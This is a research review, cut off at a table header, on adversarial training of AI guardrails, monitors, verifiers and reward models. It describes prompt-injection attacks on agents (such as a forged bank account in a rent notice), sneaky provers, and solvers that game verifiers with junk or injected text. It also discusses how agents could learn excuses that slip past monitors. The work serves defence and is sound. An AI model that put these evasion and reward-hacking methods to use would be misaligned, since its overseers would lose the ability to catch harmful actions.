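*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) improves an attacker and a guardrail in turn. The guardrail's main task is to determine whether a user gave permission for an action. Man, Shang and colleagues saved a copy of each side after every update and tested all the attackers against all the guardrails. Their results show what each round achieved, which a single iteration of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 could not show. They also provide a small working example of the adversarial games that Apollo has proposed.

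Like a monitor, FORK's guardrail reads the record of an agent's work and looks for harmful actions. But it judges each proposed action before it runs, and writes a message to the agent when it refuses one. Its opponent is an outsider who manipulates the agent, whereas a monitor may also face an agent that misbehaves on its own.

### What a refusal reveals

In FORK, an agent uses tools such as email or a bank account on a user's behalf. The guardrail approves or rejects each tool call or reply the agent proposes. The attacker can rewrite both the user's message and the tool results before the agent sees them, and tries to cause a specific harmful effect, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

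The guardrail receives the user's original request through a channel the attacker cannot tamper with, along with the operator's description of the agent and its tools. It also sees its own earlier decisions and the transcript so far, with each part of the transcript tagged by source. If the agent proposes several calls at once, the guardrail judges them together, because an attacker can split one harmful effect across calls that each look harmless.

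A fixed prompt includes the rule that only the operator's description and the user's authenticated request can authorise a new action with real consequences. Tool results and unverified messages can supply facts but never permission. The rule is a simple defence against one kind of persuasion, the false claim that the user has already agreed. A monitor could apply the same rule if the operator stored the user's messages separately from anything the agent or a third party wrote. The rule would not determine whether a vague request, such as tidying a folder, permits deleting a backup.

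Refusals are hard to word because both the agent and the attacker read them. In one example, a user asks the agent to adjust the rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The notice raises the rent by €100, and the attacker has added a new bank account to the notice. The agent proposes a payment with the new amount and the new account, which the guardrail should reject. If the guardrail gives only a fixed refusal, the agent may abandon the rent increase as well. If it explains what evidence would justify a new recipient, the attacker learns what to forge. It is safer for the guardrail to point out that the user's request covers the amount but not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn what false claim would get the new account approved.

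The same problem could arise in Anthropic's auto mode, which gives the agent a reason when it blocks an action. OpenAI's monitor reports to people after the agent has acted, so the agent learns much less from its verdicts.

### One round of updates

In FORK, the attacker and the guardrail are each a language model with a library of written skills. An update rewrites that library, so in the formula R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X, C) it changes the context C and leaves the weights θ fixed. This makes FORK closer to Storf and colleagues' prompt optimisation than to fine-tuning. It can show what happens over repeated rounds, but not how much robustness a monitor could gain from changes to its weights.

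The guardrail has decision skills for when to approve or reject, and disclosure skills for what to include in a refusal. One decision skill is to keep rejecting an outcome it has already rejected, even if the agent proposes another route to it. Another, which came from harmless tasks the guardrail had wrongly blocked, is to approve narrow, read-only lookups. Most decision skills also list cases where they don't apply, so that a lesson from one attack doesn't make the guardrail more likely to refuse in general.

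Both sides started with empty libraries. Man and colleagues wrote 65 training pairs, each consisting of a harmless task and a harmful goal in the same environment with the same tools, so the guardrail could not separate them by topic. A round then ran as follows:

1. The training program chose up to three opponents from the saved versions of the other side.
2. The attacker made five attempts at each harmful goal, one after another. Before each new attempt it received a summary of the earlier ones, including every refusal message.
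3. A program checked the state of the environment to see whether the harm had occurred. Claims of success did not count, but harm that somebody later reversed did.
4. A language model compared the successes with the failures and drew lessons from them, and another used the lessons to revise one side's library.

Claude Sonnet 5 played the attacker, and Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, was the guardrail. Claude Sonnet 5 also wrote the lessons for both sides, basing the attacker's only on what a real attacker could see and the guardrail's on the full record. That record included harmless tasks run with no attacker, because otherwise a guardrail that rejected everything would have looked perfect. Each side received four updates, starting with the attacker.

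### Every attacker against every guardrail

If attacks succeed less often after a round, the guardrail may have improved or the attacker may have become worse. A cross-play table can show which happened. It has a row for each saved attacker and a column for each saved guardrail, and each cell gives the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieved within five attempts. A row shows how one attacker does against successive guardrails, and a column shows how successive attackers do against one guardrail.

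The averages over all attackers were as follows, in percent. The first row is calculated from the reported improvements.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 40.6 |
| Before any update | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| After the first update | 36.5 | 63.0 |
| After the second update | 32.7 | 64.1 |
| After the third and fourth updates | 32.7 to 37.5 | 61.7 to 64.1 |

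The first update lowered attack success by 14.5 percentage points and the second by another 3.8. The last two brought no further improvement, and Man and colleagues chose the guardrail from the second update for deployment.

After each of the first three guardrail updates, the next version of the attacker recovered slightly. Its success rate rose from 35.9% to 37.5% against the first updated guardrail, from 31.2% to 35.9% against the second and from 37.5% to 39.1% against the third. One of the 65 pairs is about 1.5 points, so the attacker gained roughly one harmful goal in the first round, three in the second and one in the third. It never regained the success rate it had against the original guardrail.

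The paper describes all these results as in-sample, because the same 65 pairs were also used for training and for choosing which guardrail to deploy. The levelling off may mean that the attacker and guardrail had reached a balance, or only that there was little more to learn from 65 pairs.

### New tasks and the cost to harmless work

To test the chosen guardrail on tasks it had not seen, Man and colleagues built FORK-World, a set of 677 scenarios adapted from published benchmarks. A different model, GLM-5, played the attacker and again read every refusal. In 474 of the scenarios there is a legitimate user with a harmless task. The guardrail's skills are plain text, so the researchers could also give them to other models without retraining. These are averages over three different agents, in percent, with harmless tasks measured when no attacker was present:

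| Guardrail model | Attack success, FORK-World | Harmless tasks, FORK-World | Harmless tasks, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks, MT-AgentRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 87.6 | 86.6 | 96.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1 | 87.1 | 84.1 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9 | 82.2 | 75.9 | 87.8 |

The loss of harmless work looks small on FORK-World partly because a task there counts as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. AgentDojo and MT-AgentRisk allow one attempt, and the Qwen3-32B guardrail lowered harmless-task completion on them by 10.7 and 8.6 points, respectively. An operator who wants a small, cheap model at every step would therefore lose more harmless work to blocking than the FORK-World column shows.

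As in Google's tests of judge models, an attack succeeds only if it both controls the agent and gets past the guardrail, so an agent that ignores the attacker makes the guardrail look better.

The training rounds explain less of the protection than these figures suggest. Man and colleagues tested the Qwen3-32B guardrail with an empty skill library on the most vulnerable agent, against which 95.0% of attacks succeeded without a guardrail. The untrained guardrail cut this to 30.3% when it gave a fixed refusal message and to 39.3% when it wrote its own explanations. The trained guardrail, which also explained its refusals, cut it to 31.1%. Training therefore removed most of the increase in attack success caused by explanations, but did no better than the fixed message. Its main benefit was that the agent completed 68.4% of harmless tasks under attack, compared with 58.6% with the fixed message.

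The fixed message is the closer comparison for a monitor that only reports a score to people. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guardrail, adding the learned skills while keeping the fixed message reduced attack success only from 22.8% to 22.6%. Most of the security seems to come from the rule about who can authorise an action and from the trusted copy of the user's request. This is encouraging for operators who can give a monitor both, but the test provides little evidence that alternating rounds would make a score-only monitor harder to manipulate.

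### Cycling, and why old attackers stay in the pool

The cross-play results suggest that later guardrail updates undid some of the earlier progress. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the guardrail from the second update. It was the strongest of all the attackers against the guardrail from the third update, so it succeeded at least 39.1% of the time there. Because the attacker had not changed, the third update probably reopened a weakness, although a difference of about five pairs could be partly chance.

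When this happens repeatedly, the two sides go round in a circle. Suppose there are three attacks and three defences, with these invented success rates in percent:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Attack B | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Attack C | 40 | 70 | 10 |

Defence 1 stops attack A, so the attacker switches to B. The defender then trains defence 2, which stops B but lets more of A through, and the attacker moves on to C. Defence 3 stops C but leaves A more effective than it was against either earlier defence. The attacker returns to A, the defender goes back to defence 1, and the cycle repeats. The average success rate over the three attacks is 40% for every defence, even though each update cuts the success rate of the latest attack from 70% to 10%.

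Keeping the old attackers in the training pool changes which updates look good. Moving from defence 2 to defence 3 cuts C's success rate by 60 points but leaves the average across A, B and C unchanged. A hypothetical defence 4 that held every attack to 20% would halve that average. A trainer using the whole pool would therefore choose defence 4, while one testing only against C would prefer defence 3, which holds C to 10%.

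FORK works out from the cross-play table how much weight each saved opponent should get. If M<sub>ij</sub> is the success rate of attacker i against guardrail j, the attackers' weights x solve

$$\max_{x}\;\min_{y}\; x^{\mathsf T} M y$$

where y holds the weights on the guardrails, and x<sup>T</sup>My is the average success rate when both opponents are drawn with these weights. The solution is the mixture of attackers that does best against the guardrails' best reply. The guardrails' weights solve the same problem from the other side. In the invented table, each attack gets a weight of one third. FORK also gives every saved version a small extra weight so that none drops out completely. GPT-Red's population of defenders, by comparison, adds variety on the other side of the game.

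The pool seems to have helped. Attack success on FORK-World was 31.1% with the full method, 36.2% when Man and colleagues trained only against the latest opponent, and 35.8% when they left the attacker untrained throughout. An improving attacker therefore didn't measurably benefit the guardrail unless older versions stayed in training. But each figure comes from a single training run, so a second run could narrow or widen the gaps.

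### Whether the attacks stay varied

A pool of old attackers adds little if they all attack in the same way. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the variety of attacks with and without a changing defender. Its method, Self-RedTeam, dates from June 2025 and trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests, so its results apply less directly to monitors than FORK's. RL updates the weights of one model that plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it deceptive, and the defender answers the rewritten request. The attacker wins if the defender helps with something harmful or refuses something harmless.

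The theoretical motivation for the method is that every answer would be safe, as scored by the reward model, if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. This assumes that refusing earns the defender a reward of zero. The defender can always refuse, so its reward at equilibrium is at least zero. If some prompt led to a negative reward, the attacker would switch to it, and the game would not be at equilibrium. But nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium, and it never will if the two sides keep cycling through strategies.

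As a baseline, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They then measured how predictable the attacks were to the original model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

Here w<sub>t</sub> is the t-th of N tokens, and p is the probability the original model assigns to that token given the preceding text. A perplexity of 8 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The attacks had a perplexity of 24.74 with self-play and 8.62 with the fixed defender.

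The self-play attacks were thus much less like what the original model would have written. Their high perplexity does not mean that they were varied or effective, since an attacker could also score high by repeating one strange paragraph or writing random characters.

A count of tactics is better evidence of variety. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 known tactics. With the fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. But self-play produced the least diverse attacks of any version when the researchers removed the private reasoning that each role wrote before acting.

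Training against a changing attacker also helped the defender. The researchers took their training requests from the plainly worded part of a dataset called WildJailbreak. Deceptive harmful requests from the same dataset succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that attacks became less varied even when the defender kept changing. They updated separate attacker and defender chat models in alternation, and the attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests. Methods that encourage variety in individual tokens hardly helped, because an attacker can vary its words without changing its strategy. The researchers think this lack of variety may explain why attacks from DAN, a collection of existing jailbreaks,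 still succeeded against their defenders about a quarter of the time.

Published results conflict on whether Self-RedTeam's more varied attacks gave better protection on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues, using figures from an earlier paper, list an attack success rate of 36.6% against a 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model, while Liu and colleagues report 22.2% for a model of the same type and size. The rate for the comparable defender trained on narrow attacks falls between the two, at 25.7%.

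Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing by turning each attack into a vector representing its meaning and averaging the distance between attacks on the same subject. After 12 rounds, three attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their spread, although they succeeded far more often than at the start. Attacks also became longer, which affects the measure. Among attacks of similar length, the loss was smaller, at 28% to 32%.

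A follow-up experiment suggests that updating the defender may only delay the loss of variety in attacks. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another against a defender that received regular updates. After 12 attacker updates, the attacker facing the frozen defender had kept 50% of its original spread, and the one facing the updated defender had kept 89%. After 24, the figures were 52% and 55%. The experiment ran each condition only once. Its defender updates were also small, and stronger ones might preserve variety for longer.

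The reward probably caused the attacks to become more alike. From the first update onward, successful attacks resembled each other more than attacks in general did, and the attacker earned no reward for variety. By the end, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's attempts began with the same four words. Counting tactics can miss this kind of convergence. In one of the earlier runs, the attacker spread its attempts more evenly over the known tactics while the attacks within each tactic grew more alike.

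Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attackers for strategies they have not used recently. Keeping a pool of saved attackers could also help. Tava's co-trained attacker was most varied after seven updates, when its attacks were 14% more spread out than at the start, so a pool that included that version would retain variety that the final attacker had lost.

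## Verifiers trained against convincing wrong reasoning

Verifiers check whether an answer or a reasoning step is correct. They have to resist confident but wrong solutions, much as monitors have to resist an agent's plausible excuses. Verifiers are easier to study than monitors because math problems have known answers, which provide correct labels however convincing a solution is. In 2024, OpenAI used such answers to train a verifier against a growing pool of saved attackers, a method that later helped FORK's guardrail.

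### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a "prover" writes solutions to grade-school maths problems and a smaller verifier scores them. The same model plays both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to get high scores for correct solutions, and the sneaky prover tries to get them for incorrect ones. All the models came from the GPT-4 family.

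Each round first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect solutions to the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. It then trained the prover by RL against the new verifier, on a separate set of problems. Both models were reset to their original weights at the start of every round, and only the verifier's training data changed, so any gain in the verifier's robustness came from the solutions that earlier provers had added.

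The most successful version of the prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here V′ is the verifier's score minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem in the same role. The value of c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and h is 1 for the helpful role and −1 for the sneaky role. If an incorrect solution scores 0.8 above average, the reward is 0.8 for a sneaky prover and −0.8 for a helpful one. A solution that scores at or below average gets a reward of −1 in either role, so the prover must be convincing to gain anything.

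The researchers also tried a reward that put the role first, giving a solution the verifier's score if it fitted the prover's role and a fixed penalty if it did not. Sneaky provers in later rounds did not consistently need more training to succeed, which suggests that the verifier was not steadily getting stronger. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the maths. A monitor that treats every injection as proof of harm has learned the same kind of shortcut. Rewarding the writers of harmless transcripts for convincing the same monitor might keep the two styles closer together.

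### New sneaky provers

The sneaky prover needed more and more RL steps to fool the verifier as the rounds went on. But it shared its weights with the helpful prover, which might have limited its ability to do so. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new provers with only the sneaky role, using the two rewards described above and, as a third, the verifier's score alone. With the first two, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.

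All three kinds of attack took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Two of the three attacks worked against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Poorly chosen settings may explain both failures.

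These tests measure how much training an attacker needs, and an attack that failed within 8,000 steps might have succeeded with more. The new provers also started from the same model as the old ones and used similar rewards, so they may not represent new families of attack. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained verifiers only against provers that maximised the score and had no assigned role. Those verifiers became more robust to sneaky provers only in some cases.

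Sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single subtle flaw, such as translating words into the wrong equation. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became less accurate at judging them over the rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If transcripts work the same way, hurried reviewers will mislabel many of the attacks a monitor most needs to learn from, a problem that labeling from an answer key avoids.

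The helpful prover learned to write solutions that were easier to check, but it solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this drop in accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes to reduce it by training a separate "translator" that turns a finished solution into a checkable one. A developer could translate an agent's reports in the same way, but the monitor would still need the original tool calls, since a translated report might not mention that the agent deleted something.

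### Corrupting one step at a time

A prover-verifier game labels a whole solution, but a monitor often has to find one bad action among many ordinary ones. Process reward models are closer to monitoring because they judge each step of a solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains one against a generator that tries to turn a correct step into an incorrect one that the reward model will accept.

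Suppose 10 pupils have an average mark of 60 and 30 pupils have an average of 80, and the problem asks for the overall average. The correct step is (10 × 60 + 30 × 80) / 40 = 75. The generator might write (60 + 80) / 2 = 70, which looks reasonable but ignores the sizes of the groups. It might also fail to introduce an error and write 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80 = 75. The payoffs are:

| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
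|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (70) | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Incorrect (70) | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Correct (75) | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct (75) | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator loses a point whenever its step is still correct, even if the reward model wrongly rejects it. This penalty serves the same purpose as the validity check in an attack on a monitor.

A program decides whether the step is correct by comparing its wording, nouns, numbers, and order of operations with those of a reference solution. Fluent prose can't sway the program, but the program may mislabel a correct step that takes an unusual route. For example, the weighted calculation with 0.25 and 0.75 might fail the comparison, and the reward model would then learn to reject valid reasoning.

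The generator and the reward model both started from Llama 3.1 8B, and training alternated between them, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training examples were correct steps from the reference solutions, and half came from current and past versions of the generator. The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces, but by the end it was taking a simple average of probabilities that it should have weighted, much as in the example above.

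Juneja and colleagues then had the reward model supervise four solver models, which could sample each step up to five times. The next table compares the solvers' accuracy under this reward model with their accuracy under ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on steps collected by tree search. The differences are in percentage points and were calculated from the paper's results. MATH500 resembles the training problems, and the other four benchmarks are held out.

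| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| JEEBench | +1.2 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.1 | +5.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| AIME25 | +3.5 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| AMC | +3.3 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over all benchmarks and 5.3 points on JEEBench, but these results average only 2.3 and 3.1. Adversarial training did not help on familiar problems and helped modestly on most unfamiliar ones. This is consistent with the generator having produced errors that ordinary training data lacked. However, the figures measure how well the reward model guides a solver, not how often a new generator could fool it.

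Training a solver against the reward model is a harder test, because the solver may learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. With this reward model, Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 and 58.6% on JEEBench, compared with 83.0% and 51.6% with ReST-MCTS. Its answers would probably have become less accurate if it had mainly learned to exploit the reward model.

The reward model still often accepted steps that used a theorem without checking its conditions, such as applying a test for alternating series to a series that does not alternate. The researchers suspect that the generator rarely managed to produce this kind of error. Auto mode's classifier made similar mistakes about what users had permitted. In both cases, the model accepted a real justification that did not apply. A monitor might never see such justifications in training unless the attacker model can write them.

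### Finding overrated replies without an answer key

The reward models used in RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, score how good a chatbot's reply is. A program can't check this, and paying people to label every attack would be expensive. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used disagreement between two reward models instead. Their method, Adv-RM, uses RL to train an attacker model with the reward

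$$r(y) = \begin{cases} R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y) > T \\ R_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

R<sub>1</sub> is the score from the targeted reward model, and R<sub>2</sub> is the score from the second reward model. T is the average score that the target gives to ordinary replies to the same prompt, and C is large enough that the second case always gives a lower reward than the first. The weight λ is usually greater than 1. With λ = 2, a reply that scores 1.5 from the target and −2 from the second model gets a reward of 5.5, whereas one that scores 1.5 and 1 gets −0.5. The reward therefore trains the attacker to produce replies that only the target scores highly.

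Bukharin and colleagues kept a reply if its target score was above T and the disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary replies. They paired each kept reply with an ordinary reply that the target had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary reply as better without anyone having to read either.

To test whether such labels are reliable, the researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Among the attacker's replies, disagreement between the two models had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, so the replies they disagreed about most were usually the worst. Among ordinary replies, the correlation was only −0.05. Disagreement is therefore useful for labelling the extreme cases the attacker finds, but it barely predicts the quality of ordinary text.

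The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against large, highly rated reward models, which gave high scores to replies with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. In each round, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attacker no longer succeeded. RLHF could then run three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before the chatbot began to exploit the scores, and the resulting chatbots were better.

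A version for monitors would look for bad transcripts that the target monitor scores low and a second monitor scores high. It would miss any manipulation that works on both monitors, because they would agree. Judges share many errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers and rewards, cites a measurement by Kohli in which nine frontier judges provided only about two independent votes.

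The labels would also be less reliable. Adv-RM can label strange chatbot replies as bad without checking each one because they usually are bad. A strange transcript may just show an agent recovering from an unusual crash, and if two monitors score it very differently, either could be right.

### A more accurate verifier that was easier to exploit

All three experiments added attacks to the training data. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning, which optimizes only for accuracy, could make a verifier easier to exploit. The verifier decides whether a solver's final answer matches the answer key, for example whether 45° equals π/4. Fixed rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones, so the researchers gave the rejected answers to a small language model. This model, like the second pass in Anthropic's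 auto mode, could only turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On answers that the rules had not accepted, its recall of correct answers rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used both the fine-tuned verifier and the original model as part of the reward to train a 7-billion-parameter solver with RL. GPT-4o, whose judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators, separately scored samples of the solver's answers.

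For about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's, then rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell. The solver had learned to output a single punctuation mark or a long run of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The solver's best average score on maths benchmarks was 55.6% with the fine-tuned verifier, 55.0% with rules alone and 57.3% with the untuned model, which the solver did not exploit. The fine-tuned verifier failed in the same way on a second maths dataset and on general science questions.

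The contradiction between better accuracy and worse training disappears when accuracy is split by type of answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\varepsilon)\,a_{\text{ordinary}} + \varepsilon\,a_{\text{junk}}$$

Here ε is the share of answers that are junk, and the two values of a are the verifier's accuracy on ordinary and junk answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on ordinary answers from 80% to 90% but lowers it on junk from 90% to 10%. If one answer in 10,000 is junk, overall accuracy still rises from about 80% to 90%. But RL rewards the solver for whatever the verifier accepts, so the share of junk can grow. If it reaches 90%, the fine-tuned verifier's overall accuracy is only 18%, while the untuned one's would be 89%.

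The fine-tuning examples came from a strong solver's attempts at maths problems. They trained the verifier to separate good attempts from bad ones, but did little to train it to handle junk correctly. Fine-tuning to improve verdicts on ordinary answers can make the verifier more or less likely to accept junk, and an ordinary test set won't show this change.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers directly for these weaknesses, using 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. The table shows the success rates of six of these kinds, in percent. xVerify-3B is a trained verifier that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning.

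| Deceptive answer | Untuned 1.5B | Fine-tuned 1.5B | xVerify-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading opening | 21.7 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Explanation in place of an answer | 25.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
| Empty symbols | 23.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 |
| Gibberish | 20.8 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Web or text formatting | 13.6 | 15.5 | 0.6 |
| Injection | 5.3 | 16.1 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier about three times as vulnerable to injections, although neither its training nor its accuracy test covered them. But it made the verifier less vulnerable to gibberish, one of the two patterns that the solver later exploited. The untuned model was also vulnerable to every pattern, and the researchers suspect that the solver was too weak to discover this. Similarly, an untuned monitor may have avoided manipulation so far only because its attackers were too weak to find its vulnerabilities.

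The two versions of the 1.5B model also had different prompts. The untuned model's prompt told it to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings. The fine-tuned model's prompt added the original question and a list of steps for comparing the answers. Some of the difference in their results may therefore come from the warning about nonsensical answers. A fairer comparison would give both models the same prompt.

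Other fine-tuned verifiers did better. General-verifier, which also reasons before deciding, raised the solver's score on the second maths dataset from 58.7% with rules alone to 60.6%. In RL, xVerify-3B's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The researchers think a verifier that writes out its reasoning gives an attacker more to influence, and that training on a direct verdict teaches a model to disregard irrelevant text. However, xVerify also differs from the 1.5B verifier in size and training.

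Like xVerify, Martin and Roger's monitors give a direct verdict, since they are trained to answer with a single token. But judging an agent's excuse may need much more thought than comparing two short answers, as xVerify does, so the advantage of a direct verdict may not carry over to monitors.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Later work suggests that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model being trained, the solver, can cause the errors. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer in 20 at random, the solver can't learn to exploit the errors, because every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted. If the errors all come from accepting any answer that contains a certain word, the solver can earn a reward every time by writing that word.

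Gupta and Joshi report experiments on both kinds of error. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any answer containing one particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an error-free verifier. When the verifier accepted answers for containing the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

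A monitor's misses can likewise be random or systematic. If a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions at random, it will soon catch an agent that keeps misbehaving. But if a certain kind of excuse causes the misses, an agent that has learned the excuse can escape every time. Recall measured on ordinary transcripts doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Li, Wu and Liu ran the closest test of the obvious remedy, adversarial training, according to Gupta and Joshi. They searched for short texts that made a judge accept wrong answers, fine-tuned the judge on them, and then trained a solver against it. Across ten runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted during training fell from 655 to 42. The fine-tuning also prevented all eight collapses that the original judges' errors had caused on two datasets. But a new search found texts that still fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75%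 and 31% of the time. The fine-tuning had removed the weaknesses that the solver was likely to find by itself, but not all those that a deliberate search could find.

Process reward models have similar problems. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against one and found that 43% of the reward gain disappeared when they rephrased the model's answers, which means much of the gain had come from style. One process reward model resisted attacks based on its gradients but was still exploited in RL.

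Of the 58 studies in the survey, only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during RL, each on one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on verifying the work of agents, the setting closest to monitoring.

### What an answer key provides

Even mathematical labels contain errors. In an audit by Xu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that a checker had rejected were correct. The checker had rejected these correct answers mostly because of differences in language, format or notation. A solution can also reach the correct final answer despite a bad step. In one of Juneja and colleagues' examples, a solver cancelled a factor that equaled zero and still got the right result.

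Still, errors in a maths label usually don't depend on how persuasive the solution is. A sneaky prover can write a better argument for the answer 70, but the answer in the key is still 75. Trainers can therefore keep labelling the prover's solutions however persuasive it becomes.

Agent transcripts often have nothing equivalent. When an agent deletes a user's only backup, a program can confirm the loss but not the reason for it. The agent may have misread a vague request, or it may have wanted to remove evidence of an earlier mistake, and its tool calls could be identical in both cases. Under Storf and colleagues' definition, only the second is scheming. Privileged labelling can't determine which occurred unless the trainers planted the misbehaviour. Otherwise, most of the remaining evidence about intent is the agent's own account, which is the part of the transcript an attacker would write.

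The two settings also differ in how much training the attacker gets. Huang and colleagues' solver received the verifier's verdict as a reward in every iteration. An agent whose monitor reports only to people gets no such training, so their result overstates the danger to that monitor. The danger would be comparable if developers rewarded agents for low suspicion scores.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that trainers who lack answers for a task might train on problems that have them and hope the results generalise. They trained on a single dataset, so they did not test this. For monitors, it would mean adversarial training on sabotage that a program can confirm, then tests on cases where the facts are clear but it is unclear whether the agent had permission or what it intended.

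## Training judges to resist persuasion without ignoring good arguments

Persuasion is harder to train against than injection, because a monitor can safely ignore every instruction in a transcript but needs the agent's explanations to tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. False explanations are also harder to recognise, because the same explanation can be true in one transcript and false in another, while an instruction about what score to give is always illegitimate. A monitor therefore can't learn to spot false explanations from their wording and has to compare them with the rest of the transcript.

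### A standard from the courts

Human judges have a similar problem. According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), a judge has to be open to persuasion by either party, because otherwise there is no point in hearing them, but the verdict should depend on the merits of the case, not on which party has the better advocate.

To see how language models behave under this standard, the researchers took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each, covering both sides of every case. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. The researchers tested 20 judge set-ups, which varied in model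 size and in how much the model reasoned.

The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so if a judge ignored the quality of the arguments, each advocate would win about half its trials. For any pair of advocates, the judge's persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p<sub>2</sub> is 0.25. The maximum is 0.5.

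Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs, the more persuasive advocate won 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, it won 63% to just over 90%.

A low score on this measure can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case. It can also mean that the judge can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and chooses more or less at random. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to separate these explanations. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they had the judge decide without any arguments, and then gave it an argument for the opposite verdict only. Results for four of the judges, in percent, show why the extra tests matter:

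| Judge | Average win rate of the more persuasive advocate | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | Verdicts changed by a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
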